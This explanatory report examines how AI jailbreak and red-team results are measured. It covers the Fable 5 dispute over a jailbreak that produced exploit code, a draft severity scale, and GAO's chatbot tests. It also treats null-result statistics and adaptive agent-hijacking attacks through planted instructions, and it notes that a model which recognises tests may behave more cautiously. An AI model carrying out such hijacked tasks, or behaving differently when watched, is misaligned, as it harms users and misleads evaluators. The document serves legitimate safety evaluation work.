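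What an attacker gains from a jailbreak also depends on which requests the developer blocks. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls these extra blocks a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker can therefore get past the classifiers and obtain something Anthropic would have provided if it had been sure of the purpose.

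That is a breach, because the safeguard failed to block what it was set to block, but its severity is low. Testers who treat everything a classifier normally blocks as harmful will count such breaches as full successes, which could make a cautious system look worse than a lax one that never blocked those requests.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak.

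On June 12, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic said the same day that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without any bypass.

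Anthropic gave a fuller account on June 30, when the government lifted the controls. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several vulnerabilities. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The June 12 statement had not mentioned exploit code.

Anthropic had meanwhile tried the same tasks on other models. It reports that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

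If these results are right, the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. The results are weaker evidence about what the technique could do on harder targets. Researchers demonstrating a bypass don't need to pick a hard target, and a technique that works on easy vulnerabilities might also work on ones that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any capabilities unique to Mythos-level models, but doesn't describe trying it on harder targets. It also doesn't say how many attempts the other models had or whether it told them where to look, which can make a known flaw much easier to find.

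The exploit code is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the episode as routine defensive work. In a more detailed account of Fable 5's safeguards, published after the model's return, Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk activity it expects to block, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic may not have meant to include a short demonstration for a simple flaw. But on a plain reading, the model did something the classifiers were supposed to stop, even if Haiku 4.5 could have done it too.

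Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the reported behaviour and says it blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only a known technique, as do OpenAI's replays of old jailbreaks. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1. Mythos 5 had already returned to some US organizations after the government approved its return on June 26.

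### The government's case

The government has made much less public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The fullest account of the government's reasoning comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. It reports that officials heard within days of the launch that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

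This differs from Anthropic's account in two ways. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, whereas CNAS mentions several companies. If several teams found the weakness independently, that would suggest it was easy to find, though they could all have been using the same technique. CNAS also presents the directive as a response to Anthropic's failure to act quickly, which would make it partly a judgment about the company and not only about the severity of the jailbreak, which CNAS calls contested.

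Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. Anthropic describes Amazon's report but doesn't reproduce the prompts or say how many attempts failed. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is a notable concession because the department had sent the directive, but it is reported in Anthropic's words and without test results. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration asking for answers. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, describes the administration's standards for judging a model's security risk as opaque.

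The public evidence shows that at least one technique got past Fable 5's safeguards, but not that the technique made Fable 5 more dangerous than models already on the market, which would be the best justification for withdrawing it. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to every developer, essentially halt new frontier releases. That is probably right about the standard, if a narrow jailbreak was the government's only reason. According to CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before, even though UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that spring. The two cases are not quite alike, though, because OpenAI had updated those safeguards before the result became public, and Fable 5 was built on a more capable model.

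### Public claims and the fallback model

There were other reported bypasses of Fable 5 besides Amazon's. Anthropic said on June 12 that the potential jailbreaks people had disclosed to it were either entirely benign responses or minor findings. Someone who publicly announces a bypass, perhaps with a screenshot of a harmful answer, also has to show that Fable 5 wrote it.

It can be hard to tell which model answered a hostile prompt sent to Fable 5. When Anthropic brought the model back, it said that blocked requests would go to Opus 4.8 instead and that the user would see a notice. A detailed reply may therefore come from Opus 4.8. A cropped screenshot may leave out the notice, and a program that sends thousands of prompts might not record it.

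If Opus 4.8 wrote the answer, Fable 5's classifier worked as intended, and the attacker could have got the same help by choosing Opus 4.8 from the start. The exchange could still count as a success in a test of the whole product, since the attacker asked for something harmful and received it. But it isn't a bypass of Fable 5's classifier or evidence that the public can reach Mythos-level capabilities. If the answer solves a problem that Opus 4.8 reliably fails on, that is some evidence that Fable 5 wrote it.

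### Grading severity

The Fable 5 dispute was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. Software security uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to grade ordinary vulnerabilities. Anthropic has published an early draft of a similar scale for jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

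The level depends on scores for four properties of the jailbreak:

| Property | What it measures | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or models can do the same, or an expert has to sort good outputs from bad |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on | It works on only a single vulnerability |
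| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the known technique to a working attack | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Otherwise the scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The final level can be higher but never lower. Someone might raise it because the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

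An attack's success rate affects this calculation mainly through ease of weaponization, since a technique that works on the first or second attempt scores higher than one that needs many attempts. A jailbreak that works every time can therefore rank below one that works occasionally but gives experts something new. Publicity also affects the grade. UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would presumably score high for breadth, but zero for discoverability as long as UK AISI kept it confidential.

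Severity on this scale also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, and no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high for capability gain. The same answer from a model today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

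Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw one model, because attackers would still have the others. The comparison is less useful for judging the industry. If ten companies release models that give the same dangerous help, each can cite the other nine and grade its own jailbreak as informational.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably be CJS-0, since other models produced the same results. However, asking a model to read code and fix the flaws takes almost no skill, so the technique would score high for ease of weaponization if it had any capability gain. The two sides' disagreement about severity therefore depends largely on whether the technique could have unlocked something that other models couldn't do. The draft scale helps them state that disagreement more clearly, but somebody still has to test for the capability gain.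 A developer scoring a jailbreak of its own model also has an interest in finding no gain, and the rule against lowering the final level doesn't help if the initial score is too low.

### GAO's four tests

The Government Accountability Office's covert chatbot tests illustrate what a small number of successes can support. Its investigators ran one test on each of four platforms, and all four tests succeeded. GAO dated its report October 16, 2026, and released it on November 18.

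According to MeriTalk, GAO used survey and web traffic data, rather than random selection, to choose four of the most widely used platforms. It then randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. Random assignment kept investigators from choosing which companies got the easier scenario. But with one test per platform, nobody can tell whether a difference between two results came from the platform, the scenario or luck.

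There were many more prompts than tests. Kevin Walsh of GAO said that one company had reviewed more than 300 of the agency's prompts and found that about a third got benign answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected toward something less harmful, FedScoop reported. OpenAI, which reviewed 325 responses, said that three of them, less than 1%, fell short of its policies. Walsh replied that "we got the nefarious information that we were after".

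Both figures can be right because OpenAI's applies to individual responses and GAO's applies to whole campaigns, in which investigators kept trying until they had enough for a plan. An attacker can discard most responses and cares about the outcome of the campaign, so the 300 refused or harmless answers are little reassurance if the few others were sufficient. Those 300 answers do show that the safeguards made the result harder to get.

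The investigators ran one campaign against each platform, and each succeeded. For any one platform, one success is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100% over many repeats of the same campaign. Pooling the four tests would raise the lower limit to about 40%, but would treat four different products and two scenarios as repeats of the same test. The pooled figure also wouldn't apply to other chatbots, because GAO chose these four for their popularity.

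The tests support the claim that, in spring 2026, each of the four products could give a determined user information that GAO judged usable for planning an attack, and that one team could get it in under 12 hours. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. GAO used common bypass techniques, so an attacker wouldn't have had to invent a new one. The finding matters even if it doesn't generalize to other products, because these four were among the most used in the country.

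The accounts and model versions tested also limit the claim. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, told GAO that it applies different moderation policies to different users, and that the paid, US-based accounts in the test have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. The same prompts from a free account might have met stricter safeguards. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. These are mostly names of model families, which can include several versions with different safeguards. The tests therefore provide no direct evidence about Fable 5, for example, which came out in June.

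The results are difficult to reproduce because GAO withheld its prompts and methods for safety reasons. Anthropic asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

GAO did more than most red teams to check whether the output was harmful. Its investigators did their own research, visited sites, consulted experts and judged the plans largely viable. They also found mistakes, including inaccurate maps, and did not test every instruction for safety reasons. IBTimes UK reports that GAO assessed whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and outside sources. GAO pointed to its methodology and maintained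 that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack.

GAO's evidence is weakest on uplift. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new and says the platforms' contribution was to assemble it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". But no comparison group tried to make the same plans without AI. The investigators measured only the time taken with AI, so "weeks or months" is an assumption, though it may well be a reasonable one. A second team with the same scenarios, the same 12 hours and only a search engine could have tested it. When Anthropic raised the lack of a comparison, GAO agreed that a controlled one would be useful but said measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work.

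## What finding no successful attack shows

A null result means that no attack in the test succeeded. It can rule out high success rates, but it doesn't prove that attacks can't succeed, because a system that fails once in every 1,000 attempts will usually show no failures in 100. A short calculation gives the highest success rate that remains plausible.

As with repeated attempts at one goal, n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p will all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would make such a result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

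upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30, a shortcut that doctors call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a system gives no harmful answer to any of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The limit applies only to requests drawn in the same way, with the same judge and configuration. If the true rate were 0.57%, a test of this size would find no harmful answers only 5% of the time. The 95% therefore describes the method and is not the probability that this particular system is below the limit.

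Testers need this calculation because the usual margin of error is zero when no attack succeeds. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a success rate s as the square root of s(1 − s)/n, so with no successes the interval would run from 0% to 0%. The exact method gives a sensible upper limit, but its lower limit is always zero after a null result, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Testers therefore can't tell from a null result whether a system never fails or fails very rarely.

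A judge that misses real successes makes the limit too low. If it recognizes only half of them, the 0.57% limit should be about 1.1%. The system may also have passed by refusing everything, so testers need to report how it handled legitimate requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that its screen for genetic engineering requests refused none of 288 legitimate requests, and gives an upper limit of 1.03% on that refusal rate.

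Even a low upper limit on the success rate can allow many successful attacks. If attackers sent a product 10,000 harmful requests a day, a 0.57% success rate would give them 57 harmful answers a day.

However, the upper limit is pessimistic, which makes it a poor best guess of the success rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using such limits in later calculations to be conservative can backfire. Suppose testers try 520 prompts in each of ten categories of harm and no attack succeeds. The ten upper limits average 0.57%. Pooling all 5,200 trials gives an upper limit of 0.058% on the average rate, a tenth as much, though the rate in any single category could still be well above that.

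### How far a clean result should change a belief

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives a measure of how much finding no successful attack should reassure someone deciding whether to release or buy a system. The July 2026 preprint comes from APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company, and Kaur describes its mathematics as elementary.

Take two hypotheses about a system. Under one, it is unsafe and fails at a rate p_u. Under the other, it is acceptably safe and fails at a lower rate p_s. The chance of n clean trials is (1 − p_u)^n for the unsafe system and (1 − p_s)^n for the safe one. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

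likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

Multiplying the odds before the test that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test. If the ratio is near 1, the test provides almost no evidence about whether the system is safe.

Kaur usually sets p_s at half of p_u, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, so someone who was 50% confident that the system was unsafe should drop to about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should drop only to about 43%. The results differ because an unsafe system that fails on 1% of prompts would fail about five times in 520, so seeing no failures would be surprising, while one that fails on 0.1% of prompts would show no failures 59% of the time.

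Testers can turn the formula round before they start and work out how many clean trials they would need. These are Kaur's figures, with the safe system always failing half as often as the unsafe one:

| Failure rate of the unsafe system | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
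| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How large a shift someone needs depends on their starting odds and on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, should want those odds to fall to 1:100 before approving a release.

The required number of trials grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate, so testing becomes impractical when failures are rare enough. Kaur illustrates this with a limit of 100,000 independent trials. With that many trials, a null result can't even halve the odds that the system is unsafe if an unsafe system's failure rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For the regulator's hundredfold shift, the cutoff is about one in 11,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger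 benchmarks.

That seems right, but the cutoff depends on the budget, and ten times the money would move it tenfold. Kaur also doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the cutoff, since the rates for such harms mostly haven't been measured.

The choice of the two hypotheses matters at least as much. The ratio of 0.073, which shifts the odds about 14-fold, comes from comparing a 1% failure rate with a 0.5% rate. If the alternative to the 1% rate were a system that never fails, the same 520 clean prompts would shift the odds 186-fold. If it were a system that fails 0.9% of the time, the shift would be only 1.7-fold. Anyone quoting a likelihood ratio therefore has to give both rates. For a severe harm, even the "safe" rate of 0.5% may be far too high.

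A benchmark can also be large enough to put an upper limit on one system's failure rate but too small to compare two systems. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 3,679 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%.

### A clean result and a single failure

It would be natural to assume that one success always counts for more than any number of failed attacks. As evidence about a rate, that isn't so. If exactly one of n attacks succeeds, the likelihood ratio is

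(p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1).

With 520 prompts and failure rates of 0.1% for an unsafe system and 0.05% for a safe one, one failure multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 1.54. Finding no failures divides them by only 1.3, so one failure is the stronger evidence. At rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, finding no failures is stronger, since it divides the odds by about 1.7, while one failure multiplies them by about 1.2. For 520 prompts, Kaur calculates that the two results are equally strong evidence when the unsafe system's failure rate is about 0.13%. That rate falls as the test gets larger, because finding no failures in a larger test is more surprising.

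Kaur's illustration of this uses an unsafe rate of 1%, where a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure (measured in bits, a logarithmic scale). The example is misleading because, at that rate, both results favour the safe hypothesis. In 520 prompts, the unsafe system should fail about five times and the safe one between two and three times, so a single failure is fewer than either hypothesis predicts. Kaur's formulas imply this, and the paper mentions it, but not next to the headline comparison. With 520 prompts, a single failure favours the unsafe hypothesis but carries less evidence than a clean result only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

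In the discussion so far, each failure is one more count towards a rate. But one verified example still refutes a claim that a system can't produce a certain kind of answer, and Kaur agrees.

### Whether the test could have found a weakness

The calculations so far assume a fixed list of prompts. For a red team that adapts its attacks, Kaur replaces the two failure rates with two success rates: q1, the chance that the team's procedure succeeds against an unsafe system, and q0, the chance against a safe one. After n independent null results, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n.

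Suppose a procedure breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A safe system is then nine times as likely as an unsafe one to withstand it, so one failed attempt divides the odds that a system is unsafe by nine. If unsafe systems fail on 0.1% of a fixed benchmark's prompts and safe ones on 0.05%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure.

If the procedure still breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also breaks 85% of safe ones, unsafe systems survive 10% of the time and safe ones 15%, so a null result cuts the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5. Even five independent null results would cut them by a factor of 7.6, less than one null result from the more discriminating procedure. If q1 and q0 were equal, a null result would carry no information, however good the red team was at breaking systems.

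These rates are invented, as Kaur says, but they show why a red team's successes alone are not enough to interpret its failures. Even if a team has broken nine of the last ten products it tested, whether its failure on the eleventh is reassuring depends on the results it gets against systems that really are safe.

Nearly any system would pass a weak red-teaming procedure, so passing is little evidence of safety. If the procedure breaks 5% of unsafe systems and 1% of safe ones, finding no successful attack lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by about 4%.

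To estimate q1, testers need a positive control, a system known to be vulnerable, which they attack in the same way as the real target. Drug researchers face the same difficulty when they test whether a new drug is about as good as an old one, because finding no difference means little if the trial couldn't have found one. The international clinical trial guideline ICH E10 calls the property such a trial needs assay sensitivity, which EFSPI (2024) quotes as the "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment".

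For AI safeguards, a good control might be an earlier configuration of the same product with a weakness that the developer has since fixed. One example is the version of GPT-5.5 that UK AISI broke in six hours. A new team could have attacked both that version and the final one for the same number of hours, without knowing which was which. If the team broke only the old version, its failure on the final one would be some evidence that the final one was harder to break. If it broke neither, that failure would be much less reassuring. According to Kaur, developers routinely build models that could act as controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against those models.

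An unprotected model makes a poor control because almost any attack will work on it, so success there wouldn't show that the team could find a subtle flaw in a heavily defended product. FAR.AI's search found universal jailbreaks in two models and none in two others. The two successes serve as a rough control, but those models may have been much easier targets.

The control also needs enough trials. If a team breaks a control in three campaigns out of three, the 95% lower limit on q1 is only 37%. With q1 that low, one null result on the real target would cut the odds by at most a factor of 1.6, even if the procedure never succeeded against a safe system. Breaking it in ten out of ten would raise the lower limit to 74% and the factor to nearly four.

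*AuditLock* (2026) describes a similar problem in audits of synthetic data. The auditors included a deliberately bad dataset that was supposed to fail. In one case, its estimated error was 0.064, above the tolerance of 0.060, but the lower end of the estimate was around 0.055, so the audit hadn't shown that the error exceeded the tolerance. The paper recommends reporting such a case as uninformative.

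A failed control may also mean that the control was badly built. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) describes an audit of AI systems that detect skin cancer, meant to show which visual features the systems relied on. Before the first run, the researchers wrote into their code a rule that the audit would count only if it found the right feature in control classifiers made to depend on a known one. The audit found the right feature in the pigmentation control but missed the bluish-white veil in all four tests of the other control, so it was invalid under the rule. The researchers traced the fault to the veil control, which responded more strongly to blood vessels and pigmentation than to the veil. They then built better-matched controls, and the audit passed.

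Without the rule, the failed control would have been easy to explain away, because a red team that chooses its control after seeing the results can always find a system it can break.

### What counts as a trial

The n in these formulas is the number of independent trials, and a red team can overstate it by counting probes that depend on one another. Suppose an expert sends 100 probes to a system, adjusting each one based on the last response, and none succeeds. If the probes were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 3%. But they are steps in one person's search, and if that search started from an unpromising idea, all 100 may have failed for the same reason.

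Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. With one trial, the upper limit on the success rate is 95%, because a campaign that succeeds 95% of the time would still fail once in 20. A second trial requires running the procedure again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Five campaigns with no successful attack lower the limit to 45%, and ten lower it to 26%.

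Those limits are much higher than 0.57%, but they concern a more serious risk, that an entire campaign by a skilled attacker will succeed. A single campaign that finds no successful attack can also be good evidence if a positive control has shown that the procedure distinguishes well between vulnerable and secure systems. But we can't enter effort into the formula as though it were a number of trials. The thousands of hours spent searching unsuccessfully for a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 are relevant, but we can't convert them into a limit or a likelihood ratio without knowing how many separate campaigns they made up and how often such campaigns break a vulnerable system.

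Prompts on a fixed list aren't fully independent either. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template or paraphrase the same request, and a system that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The standard correction, from survey statistics, is the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With families of 25 and a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

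Putting 153 into the formula for the upper limit gives 1.9% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from family to family. That model gives about 1.2% for the same example. If all the trials within each family always had the same outcome, the test would have only 21 independent trials, and the upper limit would be 13%.

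Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error of Anthropic models' scores, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, RACE-H, it changed the standard error by only 10%, so testers can't apply the same correction to every test.

Testers normally estimate ρ from how successes bunch together, so they can't estimate it from a test with no successes. They have to take the value from somewhere else, such as the positive control or an earlier version of the system, or assume a cautious one. A small number of families causes problems even when some attacks succeed. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for the standard correction. In simulations reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters directly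 gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 illustrates why the trial unit matters. By Kaur's account, Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model's response was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful.

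Users receive responses, so the rate per response is closer to what they would experience. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, there were between four and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted about half of the model's responses, which is an example of clustering.

If none of the 328 prompts had produced a successful attack, the upper limit on the success rate would have been 0.91% counting by prompt, or 0.18% counting all 1,640 responses as independent. The lower figure is justified only if five responses to the same prompt provide as much information as responses to five different prompts.

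### The assumptions behind the numbers

Published failure rates for leading models are scarce, so Kaur had to assume the rates used to judge existing benchmarks. Kaur argues that the broad conclusions still hold: the benchmarks are adequate for failure rates around 1% and inadequate for rates around 0.01%. That is fair, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about which harms are common. Because nobody knows a system's failure rate before the test, it is more useful to treat p_u as a decision about the lowest rate the tester would find unacceptable. That rate might be 1% for rude jokes, which 520 prompts are enough to test, but it might be one in a million for help with a mass-casualty weapon, which no list of prompts can adequately test.

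The result also depends on the mix of requests tested. Finding no successful attack in one set of requests puts no limit on the success rate in another unless something links the two. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still be close to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question.

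The weakest part of the framework is probably q0, the success rate against safe systems. Testers can measure it only on a system they already know is acceptably safe, and red teaming is one of the main ways to find that out. Kaur suggests using an upper limit where there is no estimate of q0. If q1 is 90% and q0 is at most 50%, a null result cuts the odds at least fivefold. But that limit may be hard to defend for a long expert campaign. If OpenAI is right that every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, a strong enough team would break the acceptable systems too.

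According to Kaur, the cutoff for rare harms would be undermined by a search method for which the work required grows more slowly than the harm's rarity. Two recent methods are relevant here. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first shows how much a quick test can miss. The study sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Olmo 3 7B answered each request once, only one request (0.3%) got a harmful answer, almost a null result. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 17.9% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so false alarms may have inflated the higher figures.

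To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful answers 95% of the time. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep the original model but pause it partway through its answers and use more of their samples on those that seem to be heading towards the rare event. They note that ordinary sampling may need about a million samples to measure a one-in-100,000 event reliably.

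These methods weaken the claim that rare failures take too many samples to measure, at least for a developer. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. That would move Kaur's cutoff by a similar factor, but it doesn't establish that the number of samples needed grows more slowly as harms get rarer. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so outsiders testing a closed product can't use them. Both also estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a request that has already been written. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without attempting an attack, could change that chance by several orders of magnitude.

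A larger sample can't fix every failure of independence. If a model recognizes that it is in a test and behaves more cautiously as a result, its answers to thousands of prompts all depend on that one judgment, and they show only how it behaves when it suspects a test. A positive control may not reveal the problem, because the control may not recognize the test. In that case q1, measured on the control, will be too high for the real target, and the null result will look stronger than it is.

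## Other attackers, more effort and later dates

A success rate can change even if the system stays the same. A second red team may know better attacks, make requests that the safeguards cover less well, or keep trying longer. So a developer and a tester who agree about the configuration can still disagree about how far a result applies to other attackers and later dates.

### Attacks made for older systems

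Many tests use a fixed set of attacks that once worked on another model. Developers can train new models to resist those attacks, which lowers the set's success rate even if the new models are no harder to beat by other means. Real attackers can go beyond the set and use adaptive attacks, which they revise in response to the safeguard they face.

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a test of how much difference this makes. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agent hijacking is indirect prompt injection aimed at an agent. It succeeds if instructions planted in an email, file or website make the agent carry out the attacker's task.

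CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test framework with four simulated environments, including an office workspace and a bank. The new Sonnet resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of these attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed attacks for this model on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

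The model was the same in both tests, so the difference comes from the attacks. The 11% may have been accurate for the old attacks, but anyone who took it as the risk from a determined attacker would have underestimated that risk by a factor of seven.

CAISI also measured success separately for five tasks that an attacker might give the agent, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57%, but that average gives the harmless email the same weight as the malicious program. Attempts to steal and delete the user's files rarely worked, while attempts to run the malicious program, which could enable many other attacks, often succeeded.

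When CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack instead of one, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The single-goal formula predicts almost 100%, so some attacks evidently had very little chance of succeeding however often CAISI repeated them. To succeed at one of those, an attacker would need a new idea rather than more attempts.

### Later tests of adaptive attacks

One evaluation of a model from 2024 can't establish how much adaptive attacks matter in general, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

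Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how hard it was to beat. They also tested each defence on its own. Their results are therefore a good reason to distrust a near-zero success rate from a fixed set of attacks, but a poor guide to how much effort it would take to beat a commercial product with several layers of defence.

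About a year after its first evaluation, CAISI helped analyse a public competition with many more attackers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models, and hijacked every model at least once. Given the number of attempts, this shows only that no model was immune. Participants found far more successful attacks against some models than others.

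The competition also helps explain why fixed sets of attacks mislead. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse wasn't true. If testers collected their attacks on last year's weaker model, we should expect a low success rate on this year's stronger one, even if a new search would quickly find attacks that work. Attacks collected on the most robust model available would be a harder test for all the others.

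Attackers may sometimes gain little from adapting their attacks. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) had a language model write attacks on agents that use business software. In a sample of 96, retrying the same attack added 13.6 percentage points to the success rate, and revising it between attempts added another 8.3. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from revising ran from −4 to +21 points, so revising may not have helped at all.

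The attacker was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that normally had five attempts. A skilled person with a week would probably learn more from each failure. Separating the effect of learning from failures from the effect of making more attempts is still useful, because an adaptive red team usually makes more attempts than a fixed test does.

### Measuring effort instead

A success rate stops being useful for comparing systems once good attackers can beat all of them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so its success rate per campaign was always 100%. It therefore also reports how long its experts took to find them.

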